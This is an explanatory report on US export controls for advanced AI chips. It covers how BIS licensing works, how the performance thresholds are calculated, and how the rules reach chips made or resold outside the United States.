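# US Export Controls on AI Chips: What They Cover and How Far They Reach Outside China

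## How US export licensing works and how AI chips came under it

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict the supply of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge, gives military and intelligence use as its reason in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), saying that advanced models could help a rival develop more effective weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation.

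Restricting only direct exports to China cannot keep AI chips out of Chinese companies' reach. Chips sold in Singapore or Malaysia can be re-exported to China, and a Chinese company can buy chips through a foreign subsidiary or rent time on them in a third country's data centre. The US government has targeted these routes one by one, and much of US chip control now concerns companies that are neither American nor Chinese.

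### BIS, ECRA and the EAR

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the President signed on 13 August that year as part of a larger defence act. The statute lets BIS keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit unlicensed shipments, according to the agency's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), Parts 730 to 774 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

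The EAR covers "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civil and military applications. Under section 730.3, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, it also covers purely civilian items and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the separate arms regulations. The common description of the EAR as the rules for dual-use goods is therefore a little too narrow. A chip can fall within BIS's remit even if it has no military customer.

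BIS also does not always write the rules it issues. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), quotes a statement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the chip rule of November 2026, although BIS issued it.

### One order and three kinds of movement

A company in Singapore might order 1,000 H200 chips, which are data-centre AI processors designed by the American company Nvidia. A manufacturer in Taiwan would build the chips into servers, which would then go to a data centre in Malaysia. No party to the order would be in China, and the goods might never enter the United States.

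US law can still apply to the delivery, because the EAR cover three kinds of movement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, in the text of August 2026, defines an export as a shipment out of the United States in any manner. An export that passes through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the final destination. A reexport is a shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another, such as the servers' journey from Taiwan to Malaysia.

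An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, even if the goods don't move. The Singapore company would make such a transfer if it sold its servers to another operator in the same building, or if it kept them but put them to a different use. The controls of November 2026 on rented computing power depend on this definition.

BIS distinguishes the purchaser, who signs the contract, from the ultimate consignee, who receives the goods. In this order, the purchaser is in Singapore but the destination is Malaysia, so the invoice address is a poor guide to where the goods are going.

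### Four questions that are easy to confuse

The EAR have separate rules for jurisdiction, licence requirements, exceptions and review policy, so there is no single answer to the question news reports tend to ask, which is whether the United States has "banned" a chip.

An item is "subject to the EAR" if it falls within US export jurisdiction. This covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made goods that contain US parts or depend on US technology. An American office chair in a Singapore shop, for example, is subject to the EAR. However, BIS cautions in the same regulation that an item subject to the EAR needs a licence only where another part of the EAR requires one.

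Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. If an export needs no licence, the exporter enters the code NLR ("no license required") on the electronic export filing. The exporter certifies this itself, without clearance from BIS. Until 19 November 2026, the servers for Malaysia could be subject to the EAR and still, in practice, need no licence.

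A License Exception is a standing authorisation, in Part 740 of the EAR, to ship under stated conditions something that would otherwise require a licence. It differs from an exclusion, which stops the licence requirement from arising. The November 2026 rule contains an exclusion for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney call that an "exception", as lawyers' summaries often do, but it is not listed among the License Exceptions in Part 740.

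How BIS judges a licence application depends on the review policy that applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS is expected to deny the application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under a presumption of approval, it is expected to grant the licence. In case-by-case review, the agencies weigh each application without a stated lean either way. A licence requirement can therefore mean anything from paperwork and delay to something close to a ban. The October 2023 rule presumed denial for China, according to *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), on the legal-news site Mondaq. It presumed approval for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, unless the buyer had a Chinese headquarters or parent.

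The H200 shows how much can change while the licence requirement stays put. Until January 2026 BIS presumed denial for H200 exports to China. BIS then moved them to case-by-case review, on conditions:

- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of the same product that goes to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before they leave the country.
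- The Chinese recipient has to screen its remote users, and the applicant has to list any in China, Russia and several other countries.

All of these sales still need a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when the rules do not presume a refusal.

As worded in January 2026, the relaxation allowed case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau. Reexports of the same chips to China, such as an H200 shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai, stayed under the presumption of denial, as did sales to Chinese-owned companies in third countries.

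Before BIS denies an application, it sends the applicant a letter with its reasons. It denies the application 45 days later unless the applicant responds with a counter-argument that BIS accepts.

### What counts as "knowledge"

Several controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of some fact, for instance that a data centre will serve Chinese companies. As of August 2026, the EAR define knowledge more broadly than ordinary usage does, to include both certainty about a fact and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning more.

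So a seller gains nothing by declining to ask. BIS tells companies to look for "red flags", which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods may be headed for an improper user, use or destination. Suppose the Singapore company refuses to tell the server maker who will use its data centre. Lawyers differ somewhat on how the November 2026 rule treats such a refusal. *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), published by the law-firm directory Legal 500, reads the rule as presuming that the supplier has "knowledge". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats the refusal as a red flag that the supplier has to resolve before it ships. The second reading seems to leave more room to settle the doubt with other evidence. Under either reading, a supplier that ignores the refusal and ships anyway is exposed to liability.

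Some requirements do not depend on this knowledge standard. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule includes "knowledge" in the control on data centres, but describes the new requirement for Malaysia and four other countries only by where the chips go.

### Interim final rules, and the sequence since 2022

A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects comments, and then issues a final rule that takes effect after a delay. ECRA exempts BIS from these steps. BIS may issue a final rule without collecting comments, as it did in January 2026, or an interim final rule, which has full legal force while BIS collects comments and considers changes.

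Most of the major chip rules have been interim final rules, so companies have had to comply with them while the text could still change. Parts of the October 2022 rule took effect the day it was released, according to an alert on Mondaq, and BIS was still inviting comments weeks later. The January 2025 rule's comment deadline and main compliance date were the same day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies have had to comply with the November 2026 rule since 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

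The main steps were these:

- 7 October 2022: BIS releases the first chip rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revises; it adds advanced chips to the control list and restricts their supply to China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the licence requirement to a total of about 40 countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, with effect from 17 November.
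- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, with compliance due from 15 May.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces the rule's end in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
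- July 2026: BIS amends its country groups in favour of the United Arab Emirates, as Legal 500 records.
- 19 November 2026: BIS requires licences for five more countries, adds a control on rented computing power and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the May 2025 announcement as a plan to rescind the rule, with an instruction to BIS staff not to enforce it. Although the press release's title suggested otherwise, the rule stayed in the regulations until its formal repeal eighteen months later. As late as August 2026, Part 734 still contained the rule's worldwide provision on AI model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), companies were unsure during this period which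 parts of the rule still applied, since some of them restated older BIS guidance. Editions of the EAR from that period therefore include obligations that BIS had said it would not enforce.

### The three tests

A transaction involving chips or servers that BIS classes as advanced now needs a licence if it meets any one of three tests, unless an exclusion or a License Exception applies.

The destination test is whether the chips are going to a country on BIS's list, which had about 40 entries before 19 November 2026 and has had about 45 since.

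Under the ownership test, a buyer counts as a restricted company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS has applied this test worldwide since November 2023.

The use test, in force since 19 November 2026, depends on whether the seller has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre giving restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power.

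Opinions differ on how new the use test is. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", while the National Law Review regards the move from regulating chip shipments to regulating the remote supply of computing power as new. Both views have some support. BIS has had use-based controls on chips since October 2022, when it restricted items for supercomputers in China. But before November 2026, Chinese companies could rent capacity in data centres outside China, including some in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

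Whether the order for 1,000 H200s needs a licence depends partly on the delivery date. If the Singapore company has no foreign parent and rents nothing to Chinese customers, it could take delivery in Malaysia without a licence in October 2026. In December 2026 it would need one, because Malaysia is now on the list and the buyer has no American parent to bring it within the exclusion. If the buyer's parent company were in Shenzhen, it would need a licence in either month. If a Chinese AI developer rents the servers, the use test may also apply, even after the machines have been running in Malaysia for a year.

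## Which chips and servers are covered

The destination, ownership and use tests apply only to goods that BIS classes as advanced chips, or as servers and other products containing them. BIS lists these goods in the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that sorts controlled goods by type and performance. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

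Both entries set performance thresholds rather than naming products, so the seller of a new chip has to check its specifications to see whether it is covered. Many types of chip can fall under 3A090, including graphics processors (GPUs), tensor processing units of the kind Google makes, and chips custom-built for a single purpose.

### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and multiplying by bit length puts both chips on one scale.

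The operation in question is the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Running an AI model consists largely of doing this over and over. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and the bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Speeds on datasheets usually include this doubling already, so a seller can normally multiply the published speed by the bit length. If a chip has several processing units, the seller adds up their scores.

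If a chip handles several bit lengths, BIS counts the highest resulting TPP, based on the highest speed the manufacturer claims. But it ignores the gains from "sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in its data. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that include those gains. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, its main data-centre chip of 2022, but only half of that counts because the figure includes sparsity.

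The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. This area includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing) made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional designs found in modern chips.

### The thresholds, with worked sums

The current thresholds date from October 2023. A chip falls under 3A090.a or the less powerful category, 3A090.b, if it meets any row of this table:

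| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832.

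The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 (4,500 × 8). It does twice as many 4-bit operations per second, but its TPP is the same (9,000 × 4).

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS had set these thresholds, and the chip falls just short of meeting them. It does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the 2,400 in 3A090.b.1. The rows that start at 1,600 also require a density of at least 3.2. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with much of its computing capacity disabled, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. With the same performance, a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have put it in 3A090.b.2.

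### Servers and other products with the chips inside

4A090 covers computers, circuit assemblies and components containing at least one chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds. A commenter on the October 2022 rule asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to exempt products with only one such chip. The Bureau refused because sellers could then avoid the chip control by building chips into something larger. So the H200s in the Singapore company's order are still controlled after the manufacturer in Taiwan mounts them in servers.

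Under 4A090, however, performance counts per chip and not per server. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of almost 19,000, more than a single H100, yet none of its chips reaches a threshold and so 4A090 does not apply. Some other rules do add chips together. The November 2026 control on rented computing power, for example, has a limit of 12 million TPP, which equals about 758 H100s. (TechCrunch's figure, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), is about 750.)

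Many products that contain AI chips already fall under another entry on the list. A server that encrypts data, for example, may fall under the encryption entries. In 2022 BIS covered such products with a catch-all phrase for anything "identified elsewhere" on the list that performed as well as a 3A090 or 4A090 item. Exporters objected that they would have to treat one product as if it had two classifications, and that their compliance systems couldn't handle this.

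In October 2023, BIS added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine existing entries. These are 3A001 for electronics, 4A003, 4A004 and 4A005 for computers, and 5A002, 5A004, 5A992, 5D002 and 5D992 for information-security hardware and software. An encrypting server that contains H200s might therefore be classified as 5A992.z. It is subject to the same chip controls as a 4A090 server, but searching a shipping document only for "3A090" will miss it.

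Entry 4A090 applies to general-purpose computers, so it does not cover every machine that contains a covered chip. BIS said in 2023 that it does not class routers, switches, network-security appliances or DNA sequencers as general-purpose computers, but it warned that the information-security entries could cover some of this equipment. Separate entries cover related software and technology, such as the know-how required to produce a covered chip.

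### Why BIS dropped the interconnect test

The Bureau of Industry and Security first controlled AI chips and the computers containing them in October 2022, using a different pair of conditions. A chip was covered if it reached 4,800 on an earlier version of the TPP scale and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The bureau included the second condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share their results, so slow links should make a cluster much less useful.

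Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was essentially the same chip with links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 by slowing the H100's links in the same way. Neither the A800 nor the H800 needed a licence for China under the chip thresholds, since a chip had to meet both conditions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

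A year later, BIS wrote that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 control with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It did not name the A800 or H800, but the description fits them. The new rule covered both because it removed the interconnect condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself.

Performance density deals with a different workaround, which BIS described as buying a larger number of smaller chips that are equally powerful in combination. If a designer split an H100 into five equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,166, below 4,800, but its density would still be about 19, so 3A090.a.2 would apply. If the designer split it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of about 1,583, just under the 1,600 minimum, and would not be covered whatever its density. The buyer would then need ten times as many chips and much more wiring between them, which is presumably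 why BIS did not set the minimum lower.

In the notice announcing the 2023 change, BIS told one commenter that it was retaining the data-transfer condition, but the thresholds it adopted in the same notice do not include that condition, and companies have to follow the thresholds.

The 2023 revision also addressed exporters' complaints that the 2022 rule relied on the word "operations" without defining it, and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS considered writing a practical manual for the old measure but decided that a simpler calculation would be better. It worked out the definition of TPP with one of its technical advisory committees.

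### The letter about the H20

The thresholds did not cover the H20, and Nvidia sold it in China in large numbers. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia told investors on 15 April that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. AMD, its main American competitor, disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308 chip the same week.

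Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Several sections of the EAR allow BIS to tell a company that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence because of a forbidden use, even if the item's classification would not require one. BIS had also used one in August 2022 to stop Nvidia's sales of the A100 and H100 to China before the first chip rule came out. The National Law Review notes that the November 2026 rule gives BIS a similar power over chips that might go to data centres serving Chinese companies.

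BIS can send a letter quickly and without changing the control list, but readers can then no longer tell from the list alone which chips need a licence. The H20 stayed below every threshold in 3A090 after April 2025, so a reseller reading that entry would have found no mention of the licence requirement. The letter bound Nvidia, but anyone else needed a licence only if BIS had notified them too or if what they knew about the end use required one. BIS began granting Nvidia licences for the H20 in August 2025.

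### What falls outside

3A090 does not cover chips below its thresholds, which include most processors in phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Exporting these chips may still require a licence under another entry, or because of who will use them and for what.

Most gaming cards are also outside 3A090, which excludes chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. Marketing can therefore decide whether a chip is covered. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of about 6.6, which puts it in 3A090.a. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card with the same type of die, has a higher TPP of about 2,560 but is not covered. The distinction makes some sense because data-centre cards are easier to install in bulk, but it has little to do with the chips' performance.

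The exclusion for non-data-centre chips stops at a TPP of 4,800. BIS said the exclusion was meant to keep its expanded thresholds from catching more and more of these chips over time, but a fixed ceiling can only do that for a while because gaming cards keep getting faster. Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,285, is already above it.

AI models no longer have a separate export control. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091 to control the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. The entry applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed it in November 2026. The controls now apply to the computing power used to train models.

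### Exceptions for notified and authorised advanced computing

Some covered chips can be shipped without a licence under two License Exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). They are open to two kinds of chip:

- Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that nobody designed or marketed for data centres, such as the RTX 4090.
- Data-centre chips in the less powerful category, 3A090.b.

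Neither exception is available for the H100, H200 or B200, which are data-centre chips in 3A090.a.

BIS created NAC in October 2023 and split ACA off from it the following April. NAC covers exports and reexports to China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment under that order. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to assess the risk. On the 25th day, the exporter receives either a confirmation number to include in the electronic export filing or a message that it can't use the exception. ACA covers other destinations that would require a licence and does not require this notice.

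NAC resembles a quick licence application in that BIS can refuse, but if BIS raises no objection, the exporter can ship after 25 days. The 2023 terms barred any shipment to a military user or for a military use, and NAC could not override most of the EAR's other restrictions on particular users and uses. Nvidia released a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which needs neither a licence nor a notice under 3A090 because its TPP is only about 4,700.

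The AI Diffusion Rule made more countries eligible for license exception ACA and changed the notification procedure for license exception NAC, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It also added three more exceptions. BIS kept the one for chip manufacturing when it repealed most of the rule in November 2026. NAC and ACA are both older than the rule and exist independently of it.

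### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate in theory. Real speed also depends on how quickly data reaches the processor, from the chip's own memory and from other chips. The four versions of Nvidia's H-series show how much this leaves out:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Links to other chips (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
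| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |

The first three have the same TPP score. The H20's score is only 15% of the H100's, although the H20 moves data to and from memory about a fifth faster. The low score is a fair guide to how the H20 performs when training a large model, which takes an enormous amount of calculation. But to generate text, a chip has to read much of the model from memory for each new word or part of a word, and the processor is often idle while it waits for that data. A company running a finished model for many users could therefore get far more out of an H20 than its score suggests.

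BIS has been working to close this gap. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory next to an AI processor, as a new paragraph, 3A090.c, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* places among measures to delay China's development of advanced AI. The paragraph covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the package or stack. But it excludes memory that shares a package with a chip whose main function is processing, so it did not restrict the H20. The April 2025 letter then referred directly to memory and interconnect bandwidth, and in January 2026 BIS set limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth for case-by-case review of exports to China.

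BIS has never fully defended keeping TPP at the centre of its controls, but the complaints about the 2022 rule suggest why it does. An exporter can calculate TPP from a datasheet before shipping, without running any software, and two exporters should get the same result. A test of how well a chip runs AI models would have to specify the models and software, and it would go out of date quickly. TPP is also easy to add up across a data centre, unlike a benchmark score.

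Chip designers can easily calculate whether a chip will be covered and design it to stay below the thresholds. Nvidia put the H20 32 points below one threshold while giving it faster memory than the H100. A memory threshold in 3A090.a and .b would have covered the H20, but Nvidia could have designed around that published number too.

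## Why US law follows a chip made or resold abroad

In the order for 1,000 H200s, only the design work happens in the United States. BIS can require a licence for the later steps in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia only if the chips are "subject to the EAR".

The EAR apply mainly to items, whereas most laws with foreign reach bind particular people, such as a country's citizens or companies. If a chip is subject to the EAR, anyone who ships it or changes its use has to comply, whatever their nationality.

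### Four routes into US jurisdiction

Section 734.3 of the EAR lists the ways in which an item becomes subject to US jurisdiction. In the April 2026 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, they come down to four:

- Location: the item is in the United States, even if it is only passing through on its way between two other countries.
- Origin: the item is of US origin, wherever it is now.
- Content: the item is foreign-made but contains more than a minimal share of controlled US content.
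- Production: the item is foreign-made but is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant or machine that is.

Meeting any one of these conditions makes an item subject to the EAR. A pallet of servers flying from Taiwan to Brazil is subject to the EAR while it changes planes in Los Angeles, even if nothing in it is American. A US-made chip remains subject to the EAR indefinitely, even after several resales abroad.

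Most AI chips do not fall under US jurisdiction because of their location or origin alone. Nvidia designs the H200 in California, but the EAR treat a chip made in a Taiwanese factory as foreign-produced. US jurisdiction over such chips has to be based on their US content or how they were made.

### The content route and its de minimis limits

The permitted share of US content, called the de minimis level, is 25% of the foreign-made product's value for most destinations and 10% for a few, including Iran, Cuba and North Korea. Only "controlled" content counts, which broadly means parts that would need a US licence if shipped separately to the same destination.

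Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a $400,000 server containing $60,000 of controlled US-origin parts, or 15% of its price. That US content makes the server subject to the EAR if it is going to Iran, but not if it is going to Malaysia. The seller is responsible for determining whether its US content makes the server subject to the EAR.

For some products BIS sets no de minimis level, so any amount of the specified US content is enough to bring them under US rules. The November 2026 rule has a similar effect for data centres serving Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, a reseller that knows of such a use at any point in the supply chain cannot rely on the de minimis levels for US-origin AI chips inside a foreign-made machine, even if the chips are a small part of the machine's value.

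The US-content test still doesn't suit the H200 well. The chip's processor is made in Taiwan and much of its memory comes from South Korea, so it may contain little US content. BIS instead bases its jurisdiction on how the chip was made.

### The foreign direct product rule for AI chips

Section 734.9 contains several foreign direct product rules, each with its own list of products and destinations. The rule for AI chips is paragraph (h), the advanced computing rule. It applies to a foreign-made item only if the item meets two conditions, which BIS calls product scope and destination scope.

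Product scope depends on what the item is and how it was made. The item must be a covered chip or server, including one in a ".z" entry, or certain technology for developing or producing one. This rule does not cover a chip below the 3A090 thresholds, although another foreign direct product rule may.

The item must also have one of two links to US technology. The first is being the direct product of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and appears on a list of control entries. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a summary table, defines a direct product as the immediate product of using technology or software. The table lists 19 control entries, but the regulation listed 27 by April 2026.

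A chip also qualifies if the plant that produced it, or a "major component" of that plant, is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One machine can therefore be enough, even if it was built in Asia from an American company's designs.

A chip designed in France without American software and made in Taiwan meets the production condition if the factory uses an essential American etching machine, even if the chip contains no American parts. Almost the whole industry relies on American technology in this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in January 2025 that making chips that exceed its 2022 thresholds was "extremely challenging" without US technology, software and tools.

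### How the destination scope changed

The product scope has changed less than the destinations, which BIS widened in two stages after October 2022:

| Period | Where a foreign-made chip had to be going | Taiwanese-made H200 for an independent data centre in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| From 17 November 2023 | Countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from certain partner countries; or a restricted company anywhere | Not subject to the EAR under this rule |
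| From January 2025 | Any country | Subject to the EAR on paper, but no licence needed in practice |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Any country | Subject to the EAR, and a licence needed unless an exclusion or exception applies |

Under the 2023 version, an H200 bound for Vietnam, which was on the list, was subject to the EAR, but an identical chip from the same production line bound for an independent buyer in Malaysia was not, at least under this rule. If a dealer then sent the second chip on to China, the rule would cover that shipment.

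The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the list of countries with "any location worldwide". Those words stayed in the regulation after BIS said it would not enforce the rule, so companies had reason to doubt whether a chip made in Taiwan and bound for Malaysia was subject to the EAR. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope.

BIS probably had to keep the broader scope for the new control on rented computing power to work. That control applies to data centres in any country, but only where the chips are subject to the EAR. Under the 2023 scope, it would not have covered many Taiwanese-made chips in independent European data centres.

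Whether the rule applies also depends on the shipper's "knowledge" of the destination. This mattered in 2023, when a seller might not have known that its customer would send a chip on to a listed country. The rule now covers every country, so anyone who ships a chip knows that its destination is covered.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, as BIS (2022) confirmed for foreign direct products. For example, a Taiwanese-made H200 going to an ordinary German company is subject to the EAR but does not need a licence under the destination test.

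### Other rules of the same kind

A separate part of paragraph (h) covers chip designs, meaning technology that a restricted company has developed for producing a chip or the mask used to print one. If a designer in Shanghai uses listed American software to design a covered chip, its own design file can be subject to the EAR when it sends the file to a factory abroad.

Some other rules cover chips below the 3A090 thresholds. The supercomputer rule can apply to any foreign-made item with the required link to US technology if the supplier knows the item will go into a supercomputer in China or Macau. Another rule applies when certain companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties, take part in the transaction. Both rules depend more on the use or the customer than on the chip's performance. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the same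 method to chipmaking equipment.

BIS can also bring particular foreign-made items under the EAR with an "is informed" letter, like the one about the H20. It wrote this power into section 734.9 in January 2025. A company that receives no letter still has to determine for itself whether its items are subject to the EAR.

### Who has to comply at each step

Nvidia has the first obligation. Sending the H200's design files from California to Taiwan is an export of technology, so Nvidia has to check whether it needs a licence. This is ordinary territorial jurisdiction over an American company.

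TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, has to comply because the chips are subject to the EAR. When it releases finished chips to a packager or server maker in Taiwan, it may be making an in-country transfer. It has to classify the chips and check who is receiving them and why.

If the server maker sends the finished servers to Malaysia, it is the reexporter, and the licence requirement in force since 19 November 2026 applies to it. This is true even if the company has no presence in the United States and the shipment never passes through the country.

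The Singapore company signs the contract but may never handle the servers. It may still be the reexporter if it arranges their shipment from Taiwan. The new licence requirement also applies if the company later sells the servers to another operator in Malaysia.

A reseller far down the supply chain may not know which machines a Taiwanese factory used to make a chip. The EAR therefore contain a model certificate in which a supplier can state that an item would be subject to the EAR under one of the foreign direct product rules. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not regard it as the only check a buyer should make.

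The data centre's operator would need BIS's authorisation before renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to restricted companies. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. According to the National Law Review, the new rule requires a supplier that ships without a licence to warn the recipient about later changes in use.

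WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also describes obligations for companies that hold the hardware after export, including companies outside the United States. The only American company in this order finishes its work before the chips are made.

### Why BIS presumes that advanced chips are AI chips

A manufacturer that makes chips to a customer's design does not always know how powerful they will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that some contracts barred manufacturers from analysing confidential design files, and that performance was hard to judge from the files anyway. A customer could also order a die that appeared to have modest performance and have another company package it into a product that exceeded the thresholds.

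In October 2023 BIS told factories to treat a design as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Press reports linked the die to the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, a TSMC customer, which denied doing business with Huawei.

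BIS responded in January 2025 with its due diligence rule, which companies had to follow from 31 January. When a chip factory or an outside packaging and testing company wants to ship or transfer an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is designed or marketed for data centres. "Advanced" here means made with a 16/14-nanometre process or better, or with non-planar transistors. This definition covers many phone processors as well as AI chips.

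The presumption changes who has to prove what. If a factory cannot overcome it, the factory has to treat the chip as 3A090.a even if its real TPP is far below 4,800. The January 2025 rule gave factories and packagers three ways out:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- The factory packages the chip itself outside China and the other arms-embargoed destinations, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
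- A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

The transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 for packages without high-bandwidth memory. A factory can estimate the count by multiplying the transistor density of its process by the area of the die. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die counts as 25 billion transistors. A package with two of these dies counts as 50 billion, well over the limit.

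Transistor count is a cruder measure of AI performance than TPP, but the factory can check it without relying on the customer's claims. The attestation also covers the finished package, which makes it harder to use a small die to conceal a powerful product.

The presumption mostly affects shipments from factories to designers and packagers. It does not apply to servers under 4A090, so the Taiwanese company that builds the H200s into servers does not have to overcome it again.

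### Approved and authorised designers

An approved designer is a company that BIS and other US agencies have vetted and listed. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. A separate list of approved packagers had 24, including TSMC and Samsung. TSMC can overcome the presumption for the H200 simply because Nvidia designed it, but the chip remains under 3A090.a because of its actual performance.

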